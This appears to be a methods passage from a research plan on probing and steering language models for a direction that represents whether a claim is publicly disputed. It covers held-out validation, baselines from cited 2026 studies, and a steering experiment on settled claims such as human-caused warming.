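A probe's accuracy on new kinds of claims should count for more than its accuracy on claims like those in the training set. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) adopts this priority because earlier truth probes failed on negations. For disputed claims, researchers could train a probe on all topics but one and test it on the topic they left out. A harder version would be to train on political disputes and test on scientific ones. Researchers should also choose the probe's layer without looking at the test claims, much as Kozlowski and colleagues chose layers for their truth probes using only ordinary statements.

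The probe also needs to be compared with baselines based on models' answers, such as how much several models disagree when asked about a claim. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports that 13 models disagreed with one another much more on texts that divided human annotators. In the more reliable of the studies it covers, the models' agreement with a human annotator was about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones.

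Another baseline is to ask one model directly whether people disagree about a claim. Results from *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) suggest that this question should be separate from any request for a verdict. Xu gave four models evidence on 150 claims labelled as conflicting in AVeriTeC. The models could answer "conflicting", but they returned a one-sided verdict on 21 to 48% of the claims. When Xu asked two of them in a new conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, they recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims they had misjudged. They reported a conflict in fewer than 12% of the cases where a one-sided verdict had been right. A probe that outperforms only the models' verdicts might therefore detect nothing beyond what a separate question would reveal.

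The final step is steering. Researchers would add the disputedness direction while a model answered questions about settled claims, and count how often it described a disagreement:

effect = change in hedging with the direction − change with an equally large random direction

If steering with the disputedness direction raised hedging from 10% to 45% of answers, and steering with a random direction raised it from 10% to 15%, the effect would be 30 percentage points after subtracting the random-direction increase. A disputedness direction should also produce hedges such as "Some people dispute this", while "I am not sure" would suggest that the direction represents the model's own uncertainty.

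Human-caused warming would be a particularly useful claim for a steering test. If the direction for public disagreement captures only that, adding it should make the model mention more often that many people reject the claim, while still calling the claim true. If the model began to call the claim false or unproven, the direction would also be capturing doubt about whether the claim is true.
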